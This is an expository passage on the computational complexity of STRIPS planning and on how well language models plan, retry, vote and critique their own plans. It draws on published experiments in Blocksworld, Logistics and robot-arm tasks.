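The other half of the proof turns any computation with limited memory into a planning task. Facts record which symbol is at each position in the computer's memory, actions carry out the computation's steps, and the goal is for the computation to end with the answer yes. A correct plan then exists exactly when the answer is yes. So a program that could quickly solve every STRIPS task could also quickly answer any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with limited memory, including many unrelated to robots.

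Very simple actions are enough for this. Bylander needed only two preconditions and two effects per action, whereas the "pick up" action in the running example has three of each. Even simpler actions, with one precondition and one effect, are still a research topic (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026, *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*).

Much of the difficulty comes from actions that delete facts. If no action makes a fact false, every useful action adds at least one new fact, so the shortest plan can't have more actions than there are facts. Planning then drops to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. It is still NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP, because adding a fact can block an action that requires that fact to be false.

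When actions can delete facts, some tasks have only very long plans. The best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and $n$ discs of different sizes. The discs start in a pile on one peg, and the player has to move the pile to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, all the others must be on the spare peg. They then have to move again to get back on top of it. If $T(n)$ is the number of moves for $n$ discs, then

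$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1, \qquad T(1) = 1,$$

and so $T(n) = 2^n - 1$. Ten discs take 1,023 moves. Twenty take 1,048,575, or about twelve days at one move per second. No planner can shorten this, because even the shortest plan has that many steps.

Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, found the same thing in a version of Blocksworld with blocks of different sizes and limited room on the table. The Tower of Hanoi is a task of this type, with room for three stacks.

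### The unproved part

The PSPACE-completeness theorem shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. This rules out a fast planning method only if PSPACE contains problems outside P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Bylander pointed out in 1994 that nobody had proved that such problems exist, and this remains unproved.

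Most researchers believe it anyway, partly because they believe the stronger statement that P differs from NP. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, so a proof that P and NP differ would settle the question for planning too. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96%. His confidence had been 97% until October, when the refutation of another well-known hypothesis lowered it to 95%. It rose a point after AI systems proved a related conjecture in November.

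In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The hypothesis held that any method for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ time, for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI found a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems need a lot of time, and any bound on planning that relied on it has lost that support. The bounds may still be true, as Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

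The refutation changes nothing yet for someone running a planner. Some planners turn the question "is there a plan of this length?" into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method is no better than trying every setting of the variables for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The refutation also doesn't affect PSPACE-completeness, which never depended on the hypothesis.

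### Large spaces can be easy

Ten Tower of Hanoi discs can be arranged in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, since each disc can be on any of three pegs and its size fixes its place in the pile. Moving the whole pile to another peg takes 1,023 moves. Ten blocks in ordinary Blocksworld can be arranged in nearly 59 million ways, about a thousand times as many, but no task with ten blocks needs more than 20 moves.

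The limit of 20 comes from the shortcut of unstacking everything and rebuilding, which moves each block at most twice. Gupta and Nau showed that a program can produce such a plan in time roughly proportional to the length of the task description. The program doesn't compare candidate plans, so the number of candidates doesn't affect how long it takes. For 477 blocks, the plan has at most 954 moves.

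Bylander found a more general reason why this works. If every action changes one fact and requires only that certain facts be true, a planner can first make facts true and then make the unwanted ones false. Planning tasks of this type are in P. A slightly modified Blocksworld is one example, where every block is on the table between the two steps.

Finding a shortest plan is another matter. Gupta and Nau proved that it is NP-hard in Blocksworld, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose block A is on block C and block D is on block E, and the goal is to swap A and D:

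```
Start:   A   D        Goal:   D   A
         C   E                C   E
```

Neither A nor D can go straight to its final place, because the other one is in the way. One of them has to go on the table first, so the shortest plan has three moves. Here it doesn't matter which block is moved aside. In a larger task, the deadlocks can overlap, and moving the right block to the table may resolve several at once, so the hard part is choosing the smallest set of blocks to move aside.

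The length of the shortest plan can be written as

$$m - q + r,$$

where $m$ is the number of blocks, $q$ is the number already in their final positions, and $r$ is the smallest number of extra moves needed to break the deadlocks. In the example, $m = 4$, $q = 2$ and $r = 1$. A simple program can move each block straight to its final place whenever possible and break deadlocks arbitrarily. Gupta and Nau showed that its plans never have more than $2(m-q)$ moves, so they are at most twice as long as necessary. A robot that can put up with some wasted movement doesn't have to solve the hard problem at all.

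Ball-moving is just as easy. A program can always find a correct plan by having the robot deliver the balls one at a time, which takes at most 40 actions for ten balls. The robot can deliver them in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so there are also millions of correct plans. But these are a tiny share of the 2.1 × 10²¹ executable sequences, so a program that picked actions at random would almost never find one.

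The same goes for a language model. It writes one plan at a time without working through all the alternatives, so the number of possible plans alone can't show that it will fail. If the model has learned to unstack and rebuild, or to deliver one ball at a time, it can apply that method to a task it has never seen. Its plan only has to pass the validator, so the model doesn't have to prove that the method works or even describe it.

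The size of the search space doesn't rule out model-only planning, but PSPACE-completeness does limit it. If P and PSPACE differ, no model can solve every STRIPS task with a moderate amount of text, because it does a limited amount of computing for each word it writes. The same limit applies to every fast program, and Bylander stressed that it makes no difference whether a planner is hierarchical, reactive or anything else. Classical planners are limited too, which is why their completeness doesn't guarantee that they finish quickly. The theorem also covers the hardest tasks that anyone could write in STRIPS, including those that encode arbitrary computations, and fetching balls from four rooms is not one of those tasks.

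Bylander considered his results "not encouraging" for planners meant to handle any domain, and expected the field to turn to specialized methods for particular kinds of task. Language models are plausibly good at knowing such methods, since their training text includes many explanations of how to solve standard puzzles. This knowledge helps less when a task has no well-known method, or looks familiar but has an extra rule. For example, if the table has room for only three stacks, a model can't begin by putting ten blocks on it side by side.

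Even with the right method, the model can make mistakes when writing out the plan. To deliver ten balls, it may have to write 40 actions while keeping track of the robot, its gripper and every ball. A single wrong room number can leave the robot trying to pick up a ball that isn't there.

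## Can more attempts make up for a longer task?

A longer plan gives a model more chances to slip, and a self-correcting loop compensates by trying again. To see how far that can go, suppose the model gets each step right with probability $s$, whatever happened at the other steps, and a single wrong step spoils the plan. A plan of $L$ steps is then correct with probability

$$q = s^L.$$

Suppose also that a sound checker rejects every incorrect draft and that each new attempt has the same chance as the last. The chance of getting at least one correct plan in $k$ attempts is

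$$1 - (1-q)^k,$$

and the average number of attempts needed is $1/q$, just as a die takes six rolls on average to show a six.

| Steps in the plan | Chance that one attempt is correct, $s$ = 0.98 | Chance of success within 10 attempts, $s$ = 0.98 | Average attempts needed, $s$ = 0.98 | Average attempts needed, $s$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | over 99.9% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 36% | 99% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
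| 200 | 1.8% | 16% | 57 | 7.5 |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 24,000 | 150 |

Ten attempts are plenty for a 50-step task but far too few for a task of 200 steps, roughly the number the robot would need to deliver 60 balls.

The last two columns show that a small gain in reliability has the same effect as a great many more attempts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model completes with a given probability. For a 50% chance, the length is $\ln 0.5 / \ln s$, or about 34 steps when $s$ is 0.98 and 69 when it is 0.99. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete, whereas doubling the number of attempts at $s = 0.98$ adds only about 34 steps.

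### Attempts that fail together

The formula for $k$ attempts assumes that attempts are independent. Often, though, a draft fails because the task is hard for that model, and the next draft will probably fail too. Suppose a model solves half its tasks 80% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 40%, so by the formula it is almost certain to succeed within 15 attempts, but it will never solve more than half the tasks.

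Extra attempts helped GPT-4 in Blocksworld, but most of the gain came within the first 15. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) repeated the same prompt until a sound validator accepted a plan or the attempts ran out. GPT-4 solved 40% of the tasks with one attempt, 68% with 15 and 72% with 25. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved 99.95% with 15.

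*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that needed a median of 2 attempts on the tasks it solved and made a median of 15 on the tasks it never solved. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, 15 failures in a row would happen on only about one task in 200, so the unsolved tasks must have been much harder for the model.

The same pattern appears in software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied repeated runs of 26 AI systems on such tasks. In 83% of cases, a system's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and a task's difficulty depended only on how long it takes a person.

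*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model, had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 competition mathematics problems. If the problems were equally hard, this would imply 96% success after 10 attempts, but the measured rates for individual problems imply 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. A different model may not help much either. The success rates of a second model, Gemma-7B, had a correlation of 0.80 with the first model's, so the two mostly struggled with the same problems.

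More attempts still help, and with enough of them, Llama found a correct answer to 98% of the problems. But the gains come much more slowly than the formula predicts, and a loop can't determine in advance whether a task needs 20 more attempts or 20,000. Repeated failures are some evidence that the task needs the larger number.

### Steps that get harder in a longer task

The formula $s^L$ also assumes that every step is equally reliable, regardless of its position or the length of the task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to software tasks, but measures length by the time a person would need instead of the number of steps. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, each AI agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By 2026, Ord had concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes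 on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish that the risk of failure falls as an agent works through a task. If some tasks carry a higher constant risk than others, those still running after a long time are mostly the low-risk ones. The average risk then appears to fall even though no task gets easier.

Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, where each step uses the previous answer. Qwen3-8B, a small model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps opened a 48-step chain, it got them right in only 573 runs. If the second half of the longer chain had been as easy as the first, the chance of finishing it would have been the square of the chance of getting halfway. The actual rate was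 49.5 percentage points lower.

In a follow-up experiment, most of the drop on the first 24 steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little from asking for more steps. A robot task with more objects also has a longer description, so the same thing could happen there. If so, a value of $s$ measured on short tasks will make long ones look easier than they are.

Sinha and colleagues found another reason for reliability to fall. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked for a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first word. Yet within 15 turns the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. When they put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later on. This did not happen with models that reasoned at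 length before answering.

A loop that keeps its failed drafts also adds mistakes to the prompt. It marks them as mistakes, so they may do less harm than the unmarked wrong totals in that experiment.

None of this establishes the value of $s$, and 0.98 is far too low for recent models on some tasks. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. If $s$ were 0.98, the chance of producing a valid plan that long would be about one in 1.5 quadrillion. For an even chance, $s$ would have to be about 0.9996, or one error in 2,500 steps. One plan can't establish that rate, but it shows that a calculation based on older models can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. A model that reasons before answering can also correct mistakes before it writes the final plan, so $s$ is better treated as a summary of the finished plans than as a description of how the model works.

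### Retrying one step at a time

Starting again after a mistake at step 400 throws away 399 good steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoided this by settling each step before moving on. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes just over a million moves. Each call to the model requested one move and the resulting state. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new state to the next step. It finished the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning.

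If only two answers compete and the right one has probability $s$, the right one gets $k$ votes ahead first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^k}.$$

With $s$ at 0.98 and a lead of three votes, the chance of settling on a wrong step is about 1 in 118,000. A 500-step plan would then be correct 99.6% of the time, after about 1,560 single-step calls. Retrying whole plans would take 24,000 drafts of 500 steps, or 12 million steps. In Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, cost grows as $L \ln L$ when the system votes on every step, but exponentially with the number of steps per vote.

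Voting still depends on errors being independent, because a mistake the model makes most of the time will win the vote. In a trial that ran 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted removed some of these shared errors.

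The prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the experiment tests whether a model can carry out a given method. That strategy left only one right move at each step. A robot with ten balls to deliver can start with any of them, so the vote could split among several sensible moves unless the prompt also fixed an order. A validator can't easily replace the vote, because a move can pass validation without leading towards the goal.

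### When the checker makes mistakes

So far the checker has been sound. Now suppose it accepts a fraction $a$ of incorrect plans and rejects a fraction $r$ of correct ones. The share of accepted plans that are correct is

$$\frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r) + (1-q)a}.$$

When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 check Blocksworld plans, it accepted 18.55% of the incorrect ones and rejected 15.48% of the correct ones. If 40% of 1,000 drafts were correct, a checker with these error rates would accept 338 of the 400 correct plans and 111 of the 600 incorrect ones, so 75% of the accepted plans would be correct. If only 5% of the drafts were correct, it would accept 42 correct plans and 176 incorrect ones, and the share would fall to 19%. For the 200-step plan in the table, the share would be about 7.5%. Even if the checker's error rates don't change, its approvals are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks.

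More attempts can't raise this share. Iyengar's formula for one model and one checker also covers a loop that stops at the first accepted plan. If $g$ is the chance that the checker accepts a draft, which is the bottom line of the fraction above, the chance of ending with a correct plan within $k$ attempts is

$$\frac{q(1-r)}{g}\left(1 - (1-g)^k\right).$$

The second factor approaches 1 as $k$ grows, but the first does not change. With 5% of drafts correct and GPT-4's error rates, ten attempts end with a correct plan 18% of the time, an incorrect plan 74% of the time and no plan 8% of the time. A sound checker would give a correct plan 40% of the time and otherwise no plan. This difference matters a great deal for a robot, because it carries out a bad plan after a false acceptance, whereas a false rejection leads to one more draft.

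Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling in programming. They had models write programs until one passed a small set of tests, then checked that program against a much larger set. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the small set. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and could be zero if the penalty was large enough.

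Needing many attempts is a warning sign that an accepted plan may be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, gives a formula for the share of wrong answers among those that pass only after many tries. Suppose a checker accepts 2% of incorrect plans and never rejects a correct one. About 18% of the accepted plans are wrong if one draft in 10 passes, and about 59% are wrong if one in 30 passes.

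Asking several models to judge a plan may not solve the problem, because judges can miss the same errors, as planners can. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. If a majority vote increases the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of correct ones, a smaller share of the accepted answers will be correct. This happened on those mathematics problems, but not on a set of science questions.

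### What another round costs

A loop that keeps every failed draft sends a longer prompt each time. If the task description takes $P$ tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for) and each draft with its feedback adds $d$, the total input over $n$ rounds is

$$nP + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds. Fresh attempts use only the original prompt, so their input is $nP$. With a description of 2,000 tokens and 500 more for each draft, 10 rounds take 42,500 input tokens with the drafts and 20,000 without. For 57 rounds, the totals are 912,000 and 114,000. Feedback would have to cut the 57 rounds to about 18 to use no more input tokens than 57 fresh attempts.

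Software can reduce the computation needed to process a growing prompt. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes how serving systems store their work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt and reuse it. A system can also replace the full history with a short record of each step, as in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), although the record can leave out details that would have prevented a repeated mistake.

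Göbel and colleagues compared the token use of two approaches in Blocksworld with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Writing a complete plan and starting afresh after each failure used 44,705 tokens per solved task, including the tokens used on failures. Having the model act one step at a time in a simulator used 254,796. The simulator version solved three more tasks out of 102, using about 4.8 million extra tokens for each additional task solved. Token use is also hard to predict for a single task. *TokenCast* (2026) cites differences of up to 30 times between runs of the same task by AI agents.

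Classical planners need far less computation when someone has already written the task in PDDL. In Corrêa and colleagues' comparison, the planners ran on one processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models, needed more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, over 100 times the planners' memory limit. Aghzal and colleagues accept that a model with unlimited computation might eventually solve a task by revising its plan, but they consider this too slow and computationally demanding for long tasks where efficiency matters.

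The time needed for many attempts can also be a problem. On the tasks it never solved, Göbel and colleagues' model made about 15 fresh attempts in 180 seconds, or one every 12 seconds. At that rate, a robot would wait more than 11 minutes for 57 attempts. Running fresh attempts at the same time on different computers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens. Revisions have to run one after another, because each is based on the fault found in the previous draft.

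## Can a model find the mistakes in its own plan?

VAL can only check a plan if someone has described the task in PDDL. Self-critique, in which a model checks its own plan, requires only a second prompt. If self-critique were reliable, a robot could check its plans in a home or office that nobody had described formally. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether self-critique is reliable.

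### Is checking easier than planning?

Optimists argue from complexity theory that a plan is much easier to check than to find, so a model that can't write a correct plan straight away might still recognise a wrong one and improve it. Early papers on self-critique, including those on Reflexion and Self-Refine, reported gains of this kind. The argument is still used in *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026), which starts from a theory that checking a chain of reasoning is often much easier than producing one.

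Stechly and colleagues replied that the difference in difficulty between writing and checking a plan is a fact about algorithms. VAL can check a plan easily because it runs a short procedure. A language model predicts text whether the prompt is "write a plan" or "is this plan correct?". If its answers come mostly from recalling similar text, the complexity of the task should not affect its accuracy.

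Neither side establishes how the model checks its plan. To judge a 13-action plan, a validator updates the state 13 times. A model that answers yes or no at once has to do all of that in the computation that produces a single word. If it writes out the state after every action, each step requires only a lookup and a comparison. The optimists could therefore be right only about models that write out their checking.

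### GPT-4 as its own critic

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, gave GPT-4 100 Blocksworld tasks. GPT-4 wrote a plan for each task and then checked it in response to a separate prompt, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 55 tasks this way, compared with 40 in a single attempt and 88 when the plan validator VAL checked the plans instead. GPT-4 approved 92 of its 100 final plans, and 38 of those were wrong.

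GPT-4 had therefore accepted 84% of the incorrect final plans, far more than the 18.55% false acceptance rate in later tests by Stechly and colleagues. But the 84% leaves out the incorrect drafts that GPT-4 had rejected along the way. It covers only the plans on which the loop ended, and the loop nearly always ended because GPT-4 had approved a plan.

The later tests covered four kinds of task, with 100 tasks of each and up to 15 rounds. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, no two linked points in a network may have the same colour. The other two were Blocksworld and an obfuscated version with the same rules but misleading names. Putting a block down becomes "succumb" and holding one becomes "pain", so a model can't rely on what it has read about blocks.

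| How GPT-4 worked | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 40% | 4% | 16% | 5% |
| Self-critique | 55% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Sound checker, yes or no only | 60% | 10% | 38% | 36% |
| Sound checker, first error named | 87% | 8% | 37% | 38% |
| Sound checker, all errors named | 83% | 6% | 34% | – |
| 15 fresh attempts, sound checker | 68% | 9% | 40% | 28% |
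| 25 fresh attempts, sound checker | 72% | 14% | 44% | 42% |
| Most common of 15 answers, no check | 42% | 4% | 14% | 6% |

Self-critique lowered GPT-4's score on three of the four kinds of task. In graph colouring and obfuscated Blocksworld, this was mainly because it rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct obfuscated plans. After each rejection it tried again, and it often reached the limit on rounds with a worse answer. GPT-4 still judged 79.6% of the obfuscated plans correctly, but only because most of them were wrong, and rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%.

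Blocksworld is the closest of the four domains to robot planning, and self-critique improved performance there by 15 percentage points. GPT-4 judged plans more accurately in that domain than it judged answers in the others, though still not well. Stechly and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.8%, but their error counts (88 mistakes in 500 plans) imply 82.4%.

GPT-4's explanations for its verdicts were often wrong too. It misjudged whether preconditions held, and it flagged problems with links that were not in the network. In Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then marked it wrong.

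Stechly and colleagues concluded that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. This fits three of the four columns, where more detailed feedback changed the score by no more than four points. It is hard to reconcile with the Blocksworld column, where naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%. A difference that large on 100 tasks is very unlikely to be chance, and even 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. In the 2023 tests, the same change raised success from 74% to 86% on 50 tasks. Detailed feedback seems to have helped GPT-4 where it could already solve a fair share of the tasks, but to have made little difference where it nearly always failed.

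Self-critique also did badly outside planning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review and revise their answers to school mathematics problems. (This is not the Huang who led *Inner Monologue*.) GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the known answer to stop revision once the model was correct, so it could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

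Other gains came from a weak first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements for one writing task into the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. A later benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, finds that self-correction methods can improve accuracy, but it includes methods that use outside feedback or extra training.

### A prompt that works like a validator

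In one of their prompts, Huang and colleagues asked the model to review its answer carefully and report any serious problems, but gave it no procedure for finding them. In planning, the obvious procedure is to check the plan against the task's written rules. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) put that procedure into the prompt in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*.

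Their critique prompt contains the PDDL domain file and three instructions for every action in the plan. The model has to find the action's preconditions in the file, decide whether they hold, and then apply the action and write out the resulting state. It must not skip any actions, and it must end by declaring the plan correct, the plan wrong, or the goal not reached. This is essentially what VAL does, carried out in text. In the ball example, the critique of draft 2 would reach the fault like this:

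```
Action 4: pick up B in room 3
  robot in room 3?    true   (moved there in action 3)
  ball B in room 3?   true   (there from the start)
  gripper empty?      false  (holding A since action 2)
The plan is wrong.
```

Bohnet and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. The planning prompt included 16 solved examples. The first drafts were correct on 49.8% of tasks, and up to 10 rounds of self-critique raised accuracy to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote among five separate critiques of each draft raised the figure to 89.3%. With a perfect checker in place of the critique, the same loop reached 91.5%.

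One example has five blocks. The goal is to have block 3 on block 2, block 2 on block 5, and block 1 on block 4, where block 1 already is. Gemini found a real fault in each of its first three drafts, although in the first critique it also wrongly claimed that block 2 was not on the table. The third draft achieved the goal after six actions, but then failed because the next action was to pick up block 1 from the table, when it was on block 4. Gemini accepted the fourth draft, which is correct but has two pointless actions, in which the robot lifts block 1 off block 4 and puts it straight back.

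Bohnet and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt mattered by removing them one after another and running each version on 1,000 tasks with three to seven blocks. The first drafts were correct on about 56% of these tasks. In the table, each row uses the prompt from the row above with something more removed.

| Critique prompt | Correct after 10 rounds | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt with eight sample critiques, five votes | 84.6% | 14.0 |
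| One critique instead of five | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| No sample critiques | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| No domain file | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| No three-step procedure | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| No instruction to verify each action | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last prompt still asked the model to check the plan by reasoning through it, but this added only about one percentage point. Removing the three-step procedure caused the largest single drop, about 10 points. With a vague prompt, the model seems to have approved bad plans early. A task needs at least two calls, one for the draft and one for the critique, so an average of 3.4 calls means that the loop usually stopped after one or two drafts.

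### Harder tasks and false acceptances

Comparing self-critique with a perfect checker separates two reasons a loop can fail. If the loop does much better with the perfect checker, the model is missing mistakes. If the loop still does badly, the model can't write a correct plan even with accurate feedback. The last column of the next table is the gain from self-critique as a share of the gain from a perfect checker. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages, and in Mini-Grid, a robot finds its way through rooms using keys.

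| Tasks (Gemini 1.5 Pro, no voting) | First draft | Self-critique | Perfect checker | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, harder set | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
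| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, harder set | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

On the harder Logistics tasks, which have up to eight packages, most of the failures would remain even if Gemini never misjudged a plan. On the harder Mini-Grid tasks, self-critique added less than four points, which is within the margin of error. The descriptions in that domain are long, and the loop stopped early if the prompt reached its length limit. In obfuscated Blocksworld, Gemini was again limited more by writing plans than by checking them. Its self-critique performed nearly as well as the perfect checker, whereas GPT-4's had rejected nearly every correct plan.

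Most of Gemini's mistakes as a critic were false acceptances, and the chance of making at least one grows with each round. If the model never solves a task, a critic with GPT-4's 18.55% false acceptance rate would approve a wrong plan within 10 rounds 87% of the time.

### Undoing each action

Lee and colleagues tried a different procedure, called InversePrompt. It works like checking arithmetic, where $x + y = z$ is right if $z - y$ gives back $x$. After each action in the plan, the model writes the resulting state, names the opposite action, applies it, and compares the outcome with the state before the original action. If the two differ, the difference serves as feedback.

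In the earlier example, the action is to pick up a ball in room 2 while the robot is in room 1. The model writes a resulting state in which the robot is in room 2 holding the ball. The opposite action, dropping the ball in room 2, puts the ball back where it was but leaves the robot in room 2 instead of room 1, where it started. Comparing this state with the starting one shows that the fault is the robot's location, which the ordinary critique had got wrong.

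The method works here because the model mistakenly changed the robot's location in its description. If it had written "robot in room 1, holding the ball", dropping the ball in room 2 would have restored the original state exactly, and the impossible action would have passed. InversePrompt can catch only faults that produce a mismatch between states, so it is not a sound check. It also needs actions with clear opposites, such as pick up and put down, and some actions, such as pouring milk, have none.

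InversePrompt still did well in the Ballmoving, Blocksworld and Cooking tests. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 78% of tasks with it, compared with 61% with ordinary self-critique and 70% with the rule-based validator. But each of the six settings had only 20 tasks, so the gain over self-critique was from 73 tasks to 94. InversePrompt's lead over the validator was 10 tasks, eight of them in Ballmoving. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the two methods tied at 89%.

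GPT-4o-mini was worse at judging its plans than at making them. Across the six settings, its verdicts were correct 56% of the time with ordinary self-critique and 67% with InversePrompt. In Blocksworld with three blocks, it solved 18 of 20 tasks using InversePrompt, but only seven of its 20 verdicts were right. If those verdicts concern the final plans, it must have rejected at least 11 correct plans, and a robot that waited for its approval would not have attempted most of the tasks it could have done.

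Lee and colleagues also tested both kinds of self-critique on a real Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. The model checked each action before the arm carried it out. In a block-stacking task, the first proposed action was impossible. With ordinary self-critique, the model detected this but gave unhelpful feedback. The next proposed action, picking up block 1, was also impossible, but the model missed the error and the arm collided with two other blocks. In a salad-making task, the model using ordinary self-critique approved picking up granola while the gripper was still holding a mushroom, and the arm hit the mushroom. With InversePrompt, the model caught the error in both tasks, and the arm completed them. These demonstrations give no failure rate, but they show how a false acceptance can lead to a collision.

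### Why the findings differ

The best evidence that prompts explain part of the disagreement comes from Bohnet and colleagues, who tested Stechly and colleagues' critique prompts with Gemini 1.5 Pro, again on Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks.

| Task description | Critique prompt | First draft | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | Verdict in a fixed format | 18.5% | 19.2% |
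| Ordinary English | Step-by-step reasoning as well | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | Verdict in a fixed format | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | Step-by-step reasoning as well | 39.2% | 65.0% |

The model and tasks are the same in every row, but the gain from self-critique ranges from less than one point to nearly 26. Someone who saw only the first row would reasonably conclude that Gemini can't criticise its own plans.

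The improvement also depends on the model. With the validator-like prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% in Blocksworld and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve in Blocksworld and improved only modestly in Logistics.

Some of the gains may come from weak first drafts, as Huang and colleagues had warned. Bohnet and colleagues also tested nine other planning domains, with 21 tasks in each and one solved example in the prompt. In the Movie domain, self-critique raised success from 3.8% to 100%. But earlier researchers had solved every Movie task they tried with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and no critique. In Ferry, that simpler method had reached 95%, while self-critique reached 61.9%. This objection applies less to the main Blocksworld results, which started from a much better prompt.

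Self-critique should also be compared with asking the model for several answers. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) had DeepSeek V3 plan routes between two rooms on a small grid. It reached the goal on none of the tasks from a bare prompt and on 44% after five rounds of self-critique. Taking the most common of five independent answers gave 45%, so self-critique did no better than voting in that test.

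*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which the model that chose each action also reviewed it before the agent took it. The experiment used four models, none trained to reason at length. An impossible action ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with the reviewer and 67% without. The reviewer mainly wasted time, with 15% of attempts running out of steps, compared with 0.6% without it. It had only the information already available to the acting model and could not look up the current state. With 40 solvable tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but no model scored higher with the reviewer. The reviewer also did not identify any of the unsolvable tasks as unsolvable, though every plan for such a task is a mistake.

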